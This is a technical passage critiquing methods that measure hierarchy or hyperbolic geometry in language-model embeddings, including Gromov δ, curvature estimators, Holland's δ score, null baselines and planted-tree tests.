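Language models produce outliers of this kind in almost every text. Sun and colleagues study massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states. One or two early blocks of the network create them. Each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the large values persist until blocks near the end cancel them. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, they appear in layers 4 and 5 and disappear in layers 27 and 28.

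The affected tokens are nearly always the first token and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the start of a text, 98.4% to 99.9% of them developed massive activations, depending on the model. The outlier therefore depends far more on the token's position than on its meaning.

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these activations are hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a value of 17,536 in a single coordinate of the first token's hidden state at layer 8 of one model. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their size then changes little through the middle of the network.

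A correct calculation should give a δ_rel close to 0 in these layers. Suppose that ordinary tokens are at most d apart and the first token is 100d away from them. In a quadruple that contains the first token, each of the three sums includes one distance between ordinary tokens. By Kennedy and colleagues' bound, δ is then at most d, so δ_rel is at most 0.02. If the first token is 1,000d away, δ_rel is at most 0.002. Delimiters with massive activations have little effect on this result, because their hidden states point in nearly the same direction as the first token's. All the points then lie close to a line, which has δ = 0.

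With the first token included, δ_rel should fall to nearly 0 in the early layers, stay there through the middle ones and rise again at the end. The *Atlas* instead reports medians of about 0.995 in the middle layers. If a text has two such tokens of similar size, their long, neighbouring vectors would push the mistaken formula (L − S)/2 close to its maximum, so these findings make it more plausible that the *Atlas* used that formula.

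A score near 0 would reflect only the distance to the first token, so it would be no more informative about language than a score near 1. Leaving out the first token and the delimiters solves this. Another option is to scale all hidden states to the same length before measuring distances. Most current language models do this before each block, so the scaled vectors are closer to what the next block uses. However, scaling removes any information in the lengths.

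Including the first token can also distort comparisons between models. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing where it normalises its vectors. This reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 but barely changed the model's prediction error (a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1). If both versions' scores included the first token, the original could look up to 40 times more tree-like, even if all other tokens were arranged in the same way.

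### Noise can lower the score or raise it

Independent noise in many dimensions makes distances more equal. If we add a random vector to each point, every squared distance grows by nearly the same amount, c. The square's squared sides become 1 + c and its squared diagonals 2 + c, so

$$\delta_{\mathrm{rel}}=2\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2+c}}\right).$$

The same noise raises the score of a perfect tree. The table compares the square with four points on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3.

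| c | Square | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.103 | 0.047 |
| 98 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

At c = 98, the least tree-like set possible and an exact tree have almost the same score, and both look like trees. It doesn't take much noise to get there. In 4,096 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.03 per coordinate gives c = 8, and 0.11 gives c = 98. (The table treats c as exactly constant. At c = 98 in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distances would also vary at random by about 2, which is more than the difference between the square's sides and diagonals.)

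When a researcher is looking for a taxonomy, everything else in a hidden state acts as noise, including the word's position and the topic of the text. Averaging a word's hidden states over many contexts reduces this noise. If the noise is independent across contexts, averaging over 12 of them divides c by 12, which raises the square's value from 0.010 back to about 0.1. A score that changes strongly with the number of contexts therefore depends on noise as well as structure.

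Noise has the opposite effect on distances in a graph, such as one that links each token to its nearest neighbours. For example, consider a binary tree with 2,047 nodes, whose leaves are ten steps below the root. Linking a leaf in the left half to one in the right half closes a loop of 21 steps, and four points spread roughly evenly around that loop have a δ of 4.5. The diameter is still 20, so one wrong link raises δ_rel from 0 to 0.45. The mean δ changes much less, because at least 88% of the quadruples still have δ = 0. In a graph of tokens, an ambiguous word such as "bass" (the fish or the instrument) could create a link like this.

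In *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs*, Chen, Fang, Hu and Mahoney study a binary tree with a random link added from every leaf to another leaf, where nearby leaves are more likely to be linked. This adds about one link for every two edges of the tree. For three different rules for how quickly the probability of a link falls with distance, they prove that δ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes. The diameter grows at the same rate, so δ_rel doesn't shrink as the tree gets larger.

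The result changes if the tree already has links between neighbours. In a ringed tree, a ring connects all the nodes at each level, and δ stays below a fixed limit however large the tree is. When Chen and colleagues add the same random links to this graph, δ grows at most like the logarithm of the diameter if the probability of a link falls exponentially with distance along the ring. If the probability falls more slowly, as a power of the distance, δ again grows in proportion to the diameter. Links between distant branches therefore damage the tree structure much more than links between close relatives.

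### What a paper needs to report

Most of these effects are easy to check if a paper gives the following details:

- **Vectors:** the model, the layer, any scaling of the vectors, and the distance.
- **Points:** how the researchers chose the tokens, how many different ones each set contains, and whether they kept repeats, the first token and delimiters.
- **Quadruples:** whether the code checks all of them, those with one base point (and which one), or a random sample of a stated size.
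- **Score:** whether it is a maximum, a percentile or a mean, with or without the factor 2.
- **Scale:** the raw δ, the diameter, and the mean and median distance. A diameter many times the median points to an outlier.
- **Variation:** the spread over fresh samples of points, and the score for at least two sample sizes.

Publishing the distances would be even better, because anyone could use them to compute every version of the score. A set of 1,000 points has 499,500 pairwise distances, which take up about 2 megabytes.

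## Is a fitted curvature more reliable than δ?

Some papers report a curvature for their embeddings instead of δ, or alongside it. Unlike δ, a curvature has a sign, so in principle it could distinguish negatively curved data from points on a line or a sphere. But "curvature" can refer to several different calculations, which can give opposite signs for the same data.

### Curvature computed from δ

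The quickest method rewrites δ_rel as a curvature. Khrulkov and colleagues estimate the curvature of an image collection as −c, with

$$c=\left(\frac{0.144}{\delta_{\mathrm{rel}}}\right)^2 .$$

The formula works because δ in hyperbolic space is proportional to 1/√c, and so is δ_rel if the diameter is fixed. The constant 0.144 stands for the δ_rel of the standard Poincaré disc. The whole disc has infinite diameter, so its δ_rel would be 0 unless one cuts it off at a finite radius. A cut at radius 1 − 10⁻⁵ lies at a hyperbolic distance of 12.2 from the centre, and 2 × 0.881/12.2 gives 0.144.

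If that is how the constant arose, both numbers are wrong for this purpose. The value 0.881 is the bound for thin triangles, but the code for δ_rel computes the four-point constant, which is 0.693. The value 12.2 is the radius of the disc, whose diameter is 24.4. The matching constant would be 0.057, which would make every curvature about 6.4 times weaker. A different cut-off would change the curvatures again, because δ_rel only determines the product of the curvature and the squared diameter.

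Even with the right constant, converting δ_rel to a curvature adds no information. The conversion keeps data sets in the same order and always gives a negative curvature, even for the square (−0.06), which is as far from a tree as Euclidean distances allow. The token embeddings of LLaMA-7B have a δ_rel of 0.08 and get a curvature of −3.2, while 50 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a δ_rel of about 0.06 and get −5.8.

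Squaring also magnifies errors. If using a single base point halves δ, the estimated curvature is four times too strong. The distant fifth point from the earlier example, which lowered the square's δ_rel from 0.586 to 0.008, changes the estimated curvature from −0.06 to about −300.

### The curvature that gives the best embedding

One can also try out many curvatures and keep the one that fits best. For each curvature K, an optimiser places the points in a space of that curvature with a chosen number of dimensions. The estimate is the K with the lowest average distortion, which is the mean of

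$$\frac{|d_K(i,j)-d(i,j)|}{d(i,j)}$$

over all pairs, where d is the original distance and d_K the distance in the new space. The library of Chlenski and colleagues can embed a table of distances in hyperbolic, flat and spherical spaces, and in products of them. The method assumes that a single curvature suits all the data and that the optimiser finds a good placement.

For language models, the answer depends on the number of dimensions used for the fit. In the original dimension, K = 0 fits the vectors with no error because their distances are Euclidean. In fewer dimensions, random vectors look hyperbolic because they are nearly equidistant. Suppose we want to place 50 equidistant points in two dimensions. If we space them evenly around a circle in the flat plane, the largest distance is 16 times the smallest. On a circle of radius 100 in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the distances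 run from 194 to 200, so they are within 3% of each other. A larger circle would bring them even closer to equal, and rescaling that circle to the original radius would make the curvature more negative. Distance concentration therefore affects the fitted curvature much as it affects δ.

Some models learn curvature as a parameter during training. The learned value is even further from a measurement, since training optimizes accuracy at a task and the network can easily move its vectors to suit whatever curvature it has. In *HELM*, for example, the experts (subnetworks that each process some of the tokens) work in hyperbolic spaces with different curvatures, which start between −0.1 and −2.0. To move a vector from curvature −1 to −0.1, the model multiplies it by √10. This makes all distances 3.2 times as long but keeps the arrangement of the points the same.

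The scale can still matter for accuracy. In the attention layers of *HELM*, the attention weight from one token to another falls exponentially with their squared distance. Rescaling the same arrangement of tokens from curvature −1 to −0.1 multiplies the squared distances by ten, which concentrates attention on each token's nearest neighbours. Training could therefore settle on a curvature because it makes attention suitably sharp, whatever the shape of the data. If the model allows only negative curvature, the sign is also fixed before training.

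### Midpoints of triangles

Chlenski and colleagues also implement an estimate that Gu and co-authors proposed for graphs. It starts from a rule of flat geometry. If m is the midpoint between b and c, then for any other point a,

$$d(a,m)^2+\tfrac14 d(b,c)^2=\tfrac12\left[d(a,b)^2+d(a,c)^2\right].$$

On a sphere the left side is larger, and in hyperbolic space it is smaller. A graph has no exact midpoints, so the method takes a node m, two of its neighbours b and c, and a reference node a, and computes

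$$\xi=\frac{1}{2d(a,m)}\left[d(a,m)^2+\frac{d(b,c)^2}{4}-\frac{d(a,b)^2+d(a,c)^2}{2}\right].$$

In a star with three leaves, let m be the centre and a, b and c the leaves. The centre is 1 step from a, and the leaves are 2 steps from each other, so ξ = ½(1 + 1 − 4) = −1. In a cycle of four nodes, let a be the node opposite m. Node a is 2 steps from m and 1 step from b and c, so ξ = ¼(4 + 1 − 1) = +1. The method averages ξ over every possible reference node, including b and c, which give 0 in both examples, so the averages are −1/3 for the star and +1/3 for the cycle.

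This average mostly measures how central m is. Let x be the number of steps by which b is further from a than m is, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, and let y be the same for c. If b and c are not linked to each other, the formula simplifies to

$$\xi=-\frac{x+y}{2}+\frac{2-x^2-y^2}{4\,d(a,m)} .$$

The last term is never negative. The first term averages below 0 only if m is closer to the rest of the graph than b and c are. If every node has the same set of distances to the other nodes, as in a cycle, the average can't be negative at any node. A node that is more central than its neighbours can score below 0 even if the graph has no hierarchy.

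For embeddings, the method also needs a graph, because most pairs of tokens have no third token halfway between them. If we apply the formula directly to vectors that are all at distance 1 from each other, it gives +1/8, although these points have δ = 0. Equal distances therefore don't make the points look hyperbolic, as they do with δ, but the positive value only reflects the missing midpoint. Chlenski and colleagues list this estimator among the parts of their library they have not yet validated.

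### Curvature on a nearest-neighbour graph

The curvature that the *HELM* team measured, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, compares the neighbourhoods of two nodes. For a node i, spread one unit of mass evenly over its neighbours, and call the result μ_i. Then

$$\kappa(i,j)=1-\frac{W_1(\mu_i,\mu_j)}{d(i,j)},$$

where W₁ is the least average distance over which one must carry the mass to turn μ_i into μ_j. If the two neighbourhoods are closer together than the nodes themselves, κ is positive. If they are further apart, κ is negative.

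Take two linked nodes in a tree, each with three neighbours. One third of the mass can move 1 step from j to one of j's other neighbours, and another third can move 1 step to i. The last third has to go from a neighbour of i through i and j to a neighbour of j, which takes 3 steps. So W₁ = 5/3 and κ = −2/3. In general, an edge in a tree between nodes with p and q neighbours, at least two each, has

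$$\kappa=-2+\frac2p+\frac2q .$$

Edges in a star and in a flat square grid both have κ = 0. In a clique of n nodes, any two nodes have almost the same neighbours, so κ is (n − 2)/(n − 1).

*HELM* passes 1,000 varied text samples from RedPajama, a public training corpus, through several language models. It links each final hidden state to its nearest neighbours and plots the distribution of κ for each model. Most values are negative, and they vary widely. *HELM* takes the negative values as a sign of hierarchy and the spread as a reason to give experts different curvatures. The paper doesn't state how many neighbours each token has, and it includes no graph of random vectors for comparison.

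Random vectors would probably give negative values too. In a plane, two points within a given distance of a third are also within that distance of each other 59% of the time. In 4,096 dimensions, sharing a neighbour makes two random vectors only slightly more likely to be neighbours themselves. Among 500 random vectors of equal length, if two are among the ten nearest neighbours of a third, the chance that one has the other among its own ten nearest is about 2.5%, against 2% for a vector picked at random. The neighbour graph is then close to a random graph, which has few short loops, so most of its edges look like edges in a tree. In a large random graph with ten links per node, κ is about −1.6 for nearly every edge.

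A random graph like this is not tree-like as a whole. Gilbert and Yim found that in random regular graphs most triangles are almost as fat as they can be. This is consistent with the graph's κ, which depends only on the surroundings of an edge. *Curvature as a tool for evaluating dimensionality reduction and estimating intrinsic dimension* (Beylier, Joharinad and colleagues, 2025) points out that negative Ricci curvature does not restrict the overall shape of a space, even in smooth geometry.

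The result also depends on k, the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours among thousands of tokens, random vectors have κ far below 0. If k is large enough to link every token to every other, κ is close to +1 for any data. Reporting κ over a range of k, alongside the values for random vectors, would show how much of it comes from the graph.

Hubs, nodes with very many links, can also lower κ. In a tree, an edge between two nodes with three neighbours each has κ = −0.67, but if one of them has 100 neighbours, κ is −1.31. High-dimensional data tend to produce hubs, since a token with a short vector is relatively close to everything. But if all tokens share the same one or two hubs, the graph is close to a star and κ is near 0.

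Uneven density produces both positive and negative curvatures. When a single link joins two cliques of ten nodes, that link has κ = −1.6, while edges inside the cliques have κ ≈ +0.9. A token in a sparse region still gets k links, and if these lead to different dense groups, each one acts as such a bridge. Most of the values in *HELM* are negative, so tight clusters alone can't explain them, but a tree or a nearly random neighbour graph could.

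### Curvature from the growth of neighbourhoods

In hyperbolic space, balls contain more volume than flat balls of the same radius, and on a sphere they contain less. Scalar curvature, R, measures this for small balls. It is 2 on a sphere of radius 1 and −2 in the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1. In n dimensions,

$$v(r)= A\,r^{n}\left(1-\frac{R\,r^2}{6(n+2)}+\dots\right),$$

where A is a constant. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, used this to estimate n and R around every token embedding of three models. They count the tokens within distance r of a token and take the count as the volume. On a plot of log count against log radius, the slope of a straight-line fit gives the dimension, and the deviations from the line give the curvature. A curve that bends upwards means negative curvature.

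The table shows the medians. Scalar curvature sums contributions from n(n − 1) pairs of directions, so the last column divides it by that number to give the curvature K of a single plane.

| Tokens | Dimension | Scalar curvature | Per plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, without digits | 498 | −63 | −0.00025 |
| GPT-2, with digits | 15.8 | −2.4 | −0.010 |
| Llemma-7B, without digits | 10.5 | −169 | −1.7 |
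| Mistral-7B, without digits | 5.6 | −5,036 | −192 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the curvature is strongly negative in all three models, and that GPT-2's tokens with digits lie in a flatter region than its other tokens. But per plane, the region with digits is about 40 times more curved than the rest. For the other GPT-2 tokens, a curvature of −0.00025 would only be noticeable at distances of about 60, and their neighbourhoods have radii of about 4. Distances within these neighbourhoods are almost exactly Euclidean, so this curvature could not produce a low δ.

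The curvature values also depend on the scale of the embeddings, since multiplying every embedding by 10 divides the scalar curvature by 100. The 80-fold gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-2 could therefore come from a ninefold difference in scale.

Robinson and colleagues tested the method on shapes with known curvature. For a sphere with a true curvature of 2, the median estimate is 2.04 when distances are measured along the surface, but −0.9 with straight-line distances. For a circle, which has zero intrinsic curvature, the median estimate with straight-line distances is −1.3. Straight-line distances are shorter than distances along the surface or curve, so a ball of a given radius contains more points, which lowers the estimate. All the estimates for language models use straight-line distances.

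They didn't test random vectors, but we can roughly calculate the result. Around one of 32,000 standard Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the slope falls from about 300 where the ball contains 150 vectors to about 160 where it contains 5,000. The curve therefore bends downwards, which makes the estimated curvature positive. Distance concentration has the opposite effect on δ, making the vectors look hyperbolic. So the low dimensions and negative curvatures of Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B can't come from high dimension alone.

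The negative curvatures could come from uneven token density. The method assumes that tokens are spread roughly evenly, so that the number within a given distance is proportional to volume. Suppose points lie in a flat plane and their density grows with the distance r from one token as 1 + br², with b > 0. The count within r is then proportional to r²(1 + br²/2), and the formula returns R = −12b. A token in a sparse spot with denser surroundings can therefore get a negative curvature even when the space is flat.

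The two larger models have a feature that would bias the curve in this way. Robinson and colleagues found that the nearest 100 or so tokens in Llemma-7B, and about 150 in Mistral-7B, are all equally far from the token being examined. They suspect rounding, but the cause could also be a clump of barely trained tokens with vectors near zero, which would be equally far from any given token and closer to it than most others are. Robinson and colleagues start the fit above these equidistant tokens, but as printed, the count still includes them. With 150 extra tokens in every ball, the slope is a quarter of its true value where the count is 200 and nine tenths where it is 1,500. The curve therefore bends upwards and the estimated dimension is too low, even if the other tokens are spread evenly in flat space.

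### Where a single curvature doesn't exist

The volume formula only holds on a manifold, a space that looks flat up close and has the same dimension around every point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) test this statistically in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. Near a point on a manifold with low curvature, the plot of log count against log radius should be a straight line. If the slope changes by more than chance would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that the embeddings form a manifold near that token.

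At a threshold of 0.001, the test rejects 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance would give about 50, 32, 32 and 50. Robinson and colleagues write that the p-values they report account for multiple testing but don't explain how, so it's unclear how many of the rejections are real. A few almost certainly are, because the smallest p-value in Llemma-7B is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and 15 of its 33 rejections have p-values below 0.0001, where chance would give about three.

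A rejection can mean that the curvature is very high, or that the space isn't a manifold there. For example, a space could consist of a straight line that ends in the middle of a flat disc. Around the point where they meet, the count grows in proportion to r at small r, where most of the nearby points are on the line, and in proportion to r² at larger r. The slope rises from 1 to 2, so the curve bends upwards and the volume method gives a negative curvature, although both pieces are flat. No value would be correct, because the formula requires a single dimension n at that point.

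The dimension is also unstable at tokens that pass the test. Robinson and colleagues estimate it separately at small and large radii, and the medians are far apart:

| Model | Small radii | Large radii | 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 389 | 14 | 498 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 108 | 5 | – |

The 2024 values are for tokens without digits. The 2024 estimate for GPT-2 resembles the one at small radii, while those for Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B match the ones at large radii, so the three curvatures may describe different scales. The slope also falls from small to large radii in every model, so the typical curve bends downwards over the whole range, which would mean positive curvature by the 2024 paper's rule. The sign of the estimated curvature therefore depends on which radii the fit includes.

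### Curvature at each scale

Beylier and colleagues plot a curvature measure, ρ, against the size of triangles instead of looking for one value. They draw a ball around each of three points and choose the radii so that each pair of balls just touches. In a tree, all three balls then meet at the node where the paths join. In other spaces, the balls have to be larger, and ρ is the factor by which one must multiply the radii before all three share a point. Gromov's δ corresponds to adding a fixed amount to each radius instead.

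For an equilateral triangle with side s in the flat plane, the balls start with radius 0.5s and have to reach 0.577s. The added amount, 0.077s, grows with the triangle, but ρ is 1.155 at every size. On a circle, three equally spaced points have ρ = 2. In the hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, ρ is 1.14 for a side of 1 and 1.03 for a side of 10, so it approaches the tree value of 1 as triangles grow. A plot of ρ against s can therefore show the size at which the data begin to look like a tree, which a single δ_rel or curvature can't.

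The measure also distinguishes random graphs from trees. Let L be the typical distance between nodes in a random regular graph with n nodes. A ball of radius αL holds about n^α nodes, so three such balls have about n^(3α−2) nodes in common. They meet only when α reaches 2/3. Dividing that radius, 2L/3, by the starting radius, L/2, gives ρ ≈ 1.33. By this measure, the graph is further from a tree than the flat plane is, even though κ is negative on almost every edge.

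The difficulty with embeddings is again that the points between tokens may be missing. If the balls can meet only at data points, any set of equidistant tokens has ρ = 2, as on a circle, even if the tokens are the tips of a perfect star whose centre isn't in the vocabulary. Beylier and colleagues compute ρ on a neighbourhood graph instead of the point cloud, which supplies points in between but brings back the choice of k.

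### Which of δ's problems remain

The table compares the methods on two of the cases that mislead δ_rel: random vectors of equal length in many dimensions, and a single distant outlier.

| Method | Random vectors | One distant point | Setting that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of δ_rel | strongly negative | far more negative | sample size |
| Lowest distortion in few dimensions | strongly negative | little effect | dimension |
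| Midpoints on a neighbour graph | near zero, negative at hubs | little effect | number of neighbours |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | negative for small k | little effect | number of neighbours |
| Volume growth | positive | little effect | range of radii |

The methods based on neighbours resist outliers because a distant point is rarely a neighbour of any other point. Volume growth is the only one of the five methods that gives random vectors a clearly positive value, but it is very sensitive to uneven density, which has little effect on the conversion of δ_rel.

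Like δ, all five ignore the tokens' labels, so none of them can tell a correct taxonomy from a scrambled one.

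## Which tests can tell a real hierarchy from an artefact?

A low maximum δ guarantees that some tree has nearly the same distances as the data. For a hierarchy, the tree must also have inner branches longer than the error of the fit, and those branches must group tokens that belong together. Testing for this requires the smallest sum S, suitable baselines and the tokens' labels, none of which appear in the formula for δ.

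### What a low δ guarantees

Gromov's theorem limits the error of the tree fit, as a share of the diameter, to δ_rel times log₂(n − 2). *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* (Chatterjee and Sloman, 2019) rounds the logarithm up to a whole number. It adds that the tree can exactly preserve every distance to one chosen base point, and that the order of the error, δ log n, can't be improved.

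An error of this size can be larger than the branches that carry a hierarchy. Suppose 1,000 animal names roughly fit a taxonomy in which two names are 0.6 apart if they share a genus, 0.8 if they share only a class, and 1.0 otherwise. Every inner branch is then 0.1 long. With a δ_rel of 0.02, the theorem allows errors of up to 0.2, so a pair 0.8 apart could be 0.6 apart in the fitted tree, as if both animals belonged to the same genus. The bound is shorter than one branch only if δ_rel is below 0.01. For a prompt of 50 tokens with a δ_rel of 0.06, the lowest score that Yang and colleagues report for token embeddings, the bound is 0.36.

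Chatterjee and Sloman also prove a version for averages. It starts from a similarity s between 0 and b, such as the Gromov product at a base point, and three random points X, Y and Z:

$$\mathrm{Hyp}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;\min\{s(X,Z),s(Y,Z)\}-s(X,Y)\}\big].$$

For Gromov products, Hyp is one third of the mean δ over quadruples that contain the base point, because only one of the three ways to choose the pair (X,Y) gives a positive value. If Hyp is small enough, the Gromov products of some tree are close to s on average, however many points there are. Chatterjee and Sloman couldn't say how small Hyp must be, because their proof uses Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a graph theory result that gives no useful numbers.

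Yim (2026), in *A quantitative tree-likeness bound from average hyperbolicity*, found an explicit bound with a simpler construction:

$$\text{mean error}\le 2.852\,\sqrt[3]{b^2\,\mathrm{Hyp}} .$$

Suppose we link any two points whose similarity is at least some threshold. In a tree, two points linked to the same third point are also linked to each other, so the links form separate groups, which split further as the threshold rises. In other data, some triples break this rule, and their frequency, summed over all thresholds, equals Hyp. Yim picks random points as pivots and groups every point with the first pivot it is linked to. As the threshold rises, these groups may split but never merge, so they form a tree. The tree's error depends on how often the triples that break the rule include a pivot.

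For Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions, with a mean δ of 0.42 and typical distances of 90.5, this bound is about 30, a third of the typical distance. A star, which has no groups and gives every pair the same Gromov product, has a mean error of only about 0.5.

Yim also constructs an example with ten pairs of groups, in which every token has similarity 1 to the tokens in its partner group and 0 to all others, including those in its own group. Hyp is only 0.0025, but the lowest mean error any tree can achieve is 0.05, and a tree without groups achieves it.

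### A score that uses the smallest sum

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have the same problem, and Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, proposed a way to assess how tree-like a table of distances is before fitting a tree. Their score is usually called the δ score, but it differs from Gromov's δ. With the same three sums S ≤ M ≤ L,

$$h=\frac{L-M}{L-S}.$$

The score h is 0 if the two largest sums are equal and S is smaller, as in a tree with an inner branch. It is 1 if the two smallest sums are equal. The score of the whole set is the average of h over all quadruples.

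In an exact star, all three sums are equal, so h is 0/0. *On the shape and fabric of human history* (Gray, Bryant and Greenhill, 2010) sets h to 0 in that case, as does Potts and Schliep's code in *R/delta.score.R*, which checks whether L − S is exactly zero. If rounding makes the sums differ in the last decimal place, the same star can get any score between 0 and 1.

If the three sums vary independently around a common value, with the same symmetric distribution, M is as likely to be close to L as to S, so h averages 0.5. This is the case for Gaussian points in many dimensions. The table compares the two scores on earlier examples, where c is the amount that noise adds to every squared distance.

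| Data | δ_rel | Holland score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of four animals | 0 | 0 |
| Exact star | 0 | undefined |
| Square | 0.586 | 1 |
| Square and a fifth point 100 away | 0.008 | 1 |
| Square with noise, c = 98 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Line with noise, c = 98 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian points, 4,096 dimensions | 0.009 (mean) | 0.5 |
| Perpendicular vectors, lengths 1 to 4 | 0.019 | 0.19 |

The last five rows all have a δ_rel below 0.02, but their Holland scores range from 0.19 to 1. Adding the same amount to all three sums doesn't change h, so a distant outlier or nearly equal distances can't reduce it to 0 as they do δ_rel. The perpendicular vectors are a false positive. They score 0.19 because their unequal lengths create a branch between short and long vectors, although none of the vectors are related.

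The main weakness of h is that it becomes unreliable when inner branches are short. Suppose a quadruple has an inner branch of length ℓ, and each of the three sums has independent noise with standard deviation σ. If ℓ is much larger than σ, the average of h is about 0.56σ/ℓ, or 0.11 when ℓ = 5σ. As ℓ shrinks towards 0, the average rises to 0.5. A score near 0.5 can therefore come from a star, a real but faint tree, or random points.

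Gray and colleagues find that dividing by L − S "obscures some of the signal". They prefer to scale the distances to a mean of 1 and use (L − M)². The two scores rank their language data in opposite orders. The Holland score is 0.23 for 12 Indo-European languages and 0.41 for the Polynesian languages, while the squared gap is 0.03 for the Indo-European languages and 0.02 for the Polynesian ones. The squared gap would be a poor choice for language models because, like δ_rel, it can be low without a hierarchy. Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.0001, far lower than either set of languages.

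The Holland score can also be low when the data have groups but no deeper hierarchy. If tokens fall into five tight, equally distant groups of the same size, 67% of quadruples have either two tokens from each of two groups, or two from one group and one from each of two others. These quadruples have h close to 0 and the rest average 0.5, so the overall score is about 0.16, which is lower than the score for the 12 Indo-European languages.

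Murawaki (2015), in *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact*, found a similar effect in simulated networks of dialects that pick up words from their neighbours. In four of the networks, the dialects didn't descend from common ancestors. Two weakly linked groups of dialects scored 0.15, two centres with surrounding dialects 0.19, a single centre 0.28 and a regular grid 0.43. In a fifth network, the simulation copied one dialect to a new place partway through, which is a real branching event. This network scored 0.33, less tree-like than three of the four networks without branching.

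### Baselines without a hierarchy

A null baseline can rule out a property as the explanation for an apparent hierarchy only if the baseline and the data share that property. The table lists some baselines for language models, from the simplest to the most specific.

| Baseline | Explanation it removes | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian vectors of the same dimension | the number of dimensions | uneven variance, vector lengths, clusters |
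| Gaussian vectors with the same covariance | a low effective dimension or a dominant direction | vector lengths, outliers, clusters |
| The same, rescaled to the lengths of the real vectors | a branch between short and long vectors | clusters, effects of frequency on direction |
| Random real tokens with the same frequencies | general properties of tokens that common or that rare | clusters of related words |
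| The same network with random weights | architecture, repeated tokens, position in the text | effects of training other than hierarchy |
| The real groups, moved to equally distant centres | tight groups without nesting | a nested tree that doesn't match the taxonomy |

Khan and colleagues used the first of these for their genome embeddings, as did Jin and colleagues for their audio layers. The *Atlas* tested a network with random weights. That control is useful for hidden states, but an untrained model's token embeddings are just random vectors, so testing them adds nothing to the Gaussian baseline.

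Matching the covariance requires many more tokens than dimensions. If the true variance is equal in all 4,096 directions, a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 tokens has an effective dimension of only about 800. Random vectors drawn from it would have a δ_rel about 2.3 times too high, and the real tokens would look more tree-like than their baseline for that reason alone. Estimating the covariance from the whole vocabulary avoids this, since it contains at least 30,000 tokens in most current models.

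To match lengths, one should first subtract the mean vector from the data, because a component that all tokens share affects their lengths but not the distances between them. Rescaling changes the covariance slightly, so one needs to recheck the effective dimension afterwards.

To control for frequency, the baseline has to use tokens with matching frequencies. Shuffling the frequency labels within a sample can't do this, because δ doesn't depend on the labels. For a sample of 200 animal names, a suitable baseline is 200 other words with the same spread of frequencies. If δ is the same for both sets, the animal taxonomy doesn't explain its value.

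### Planted trees

Researchers also need to know what score a real hierarchy would get, and they can measure this by building artificial data that contains one. Each branch of a tree is assigned its own random direction, and each token's vector is the sum of the branches from the root to that token, plus independent noise. In many dimensions the directions are nearly perpendicular, so squared distances add up along each path. If all tokens have the same depth and all branches at a level have the same length, the distance between two tokens depends only on the level at which their paths split, so δ = 0 without noise.

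With noise, a longer inner branch doesn't necessarily lower δ. The table shows a calculation for two groups of tokens in 4,096 dimensions. Tokens in the same group are about 90.5 apart, and a component shared within each group moves it away from the other group. The scores are averages over quadruples with two tokens from each group.

| Inner branch | Share of the diameter | Mean δ_rel | Holland score |
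|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.008 | 0.02 |

The shortest real branch raises δ_rel by about a fifth. Without a branch, L and M are the two largest of three random numbers, which are 0.85 apart on average. With a branch, S falls well below the other two sums, so L and M are just two random numbers, which are 1.13 apart on average. Moving the groups apart also increases all distances between them and reduces the noise a little, which explains the lower value in the last row.

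A tree can therefore have the same δ_rel as its baseline or a higher one. Khan and colleagues looked for values below the Gaussian baseline, so the 18 of their 43 data sets whose values weren't significantly lower could still contain a faint hierarchy. In this example, the Holland score would detect the branch by falling from 0.50 to 0.10.

Deeper trees are harder to detect. If four levels share a total branch length of 20, each inner branch is 5 long, so the same noise is four times as large relative to the branch as it would be for a single branch of 20. A planted test should therefore include trees of several depths and flat groups with the same spacing.

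Checking that a test detects planted trees rules out insensitivity as the explanation for a negative result, but it doesn't show whether the model's own embeddings contain a tree. Yang and colleagues' check with embedded graphs was a weaker test of this kind because their network also received the graphs' edges.

### Comparing the tree with a taxonomy

For most sets of four tokens, a known taxonomy implies which of the three ways to split them into pairs should give the smallest sum of within-pair distances. For cat, dog, trout and salmon, it should be cat with dog and trout with salmon. The quartet agreement is the share of quadruples for which this holds, and computing it doesn't require fitting a tree. Random data agree with the taxonomy a third of the time. The calculation has to leave out quadruples that the taxonomy doesn't resolve, such as four mammals attached to the same node.

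Researchers can also fit a tree to the embeddings and compare the whole tree with the taxonomy. Houedry and colleagues note that two common methods, neighbour joining and TreeRep, have no error guarantees, and that a method with a guarantee on the average error is sensitive to the choice of root. A grouping that appears with only one method or one root is therefore weak evidence of a real hierarchy.

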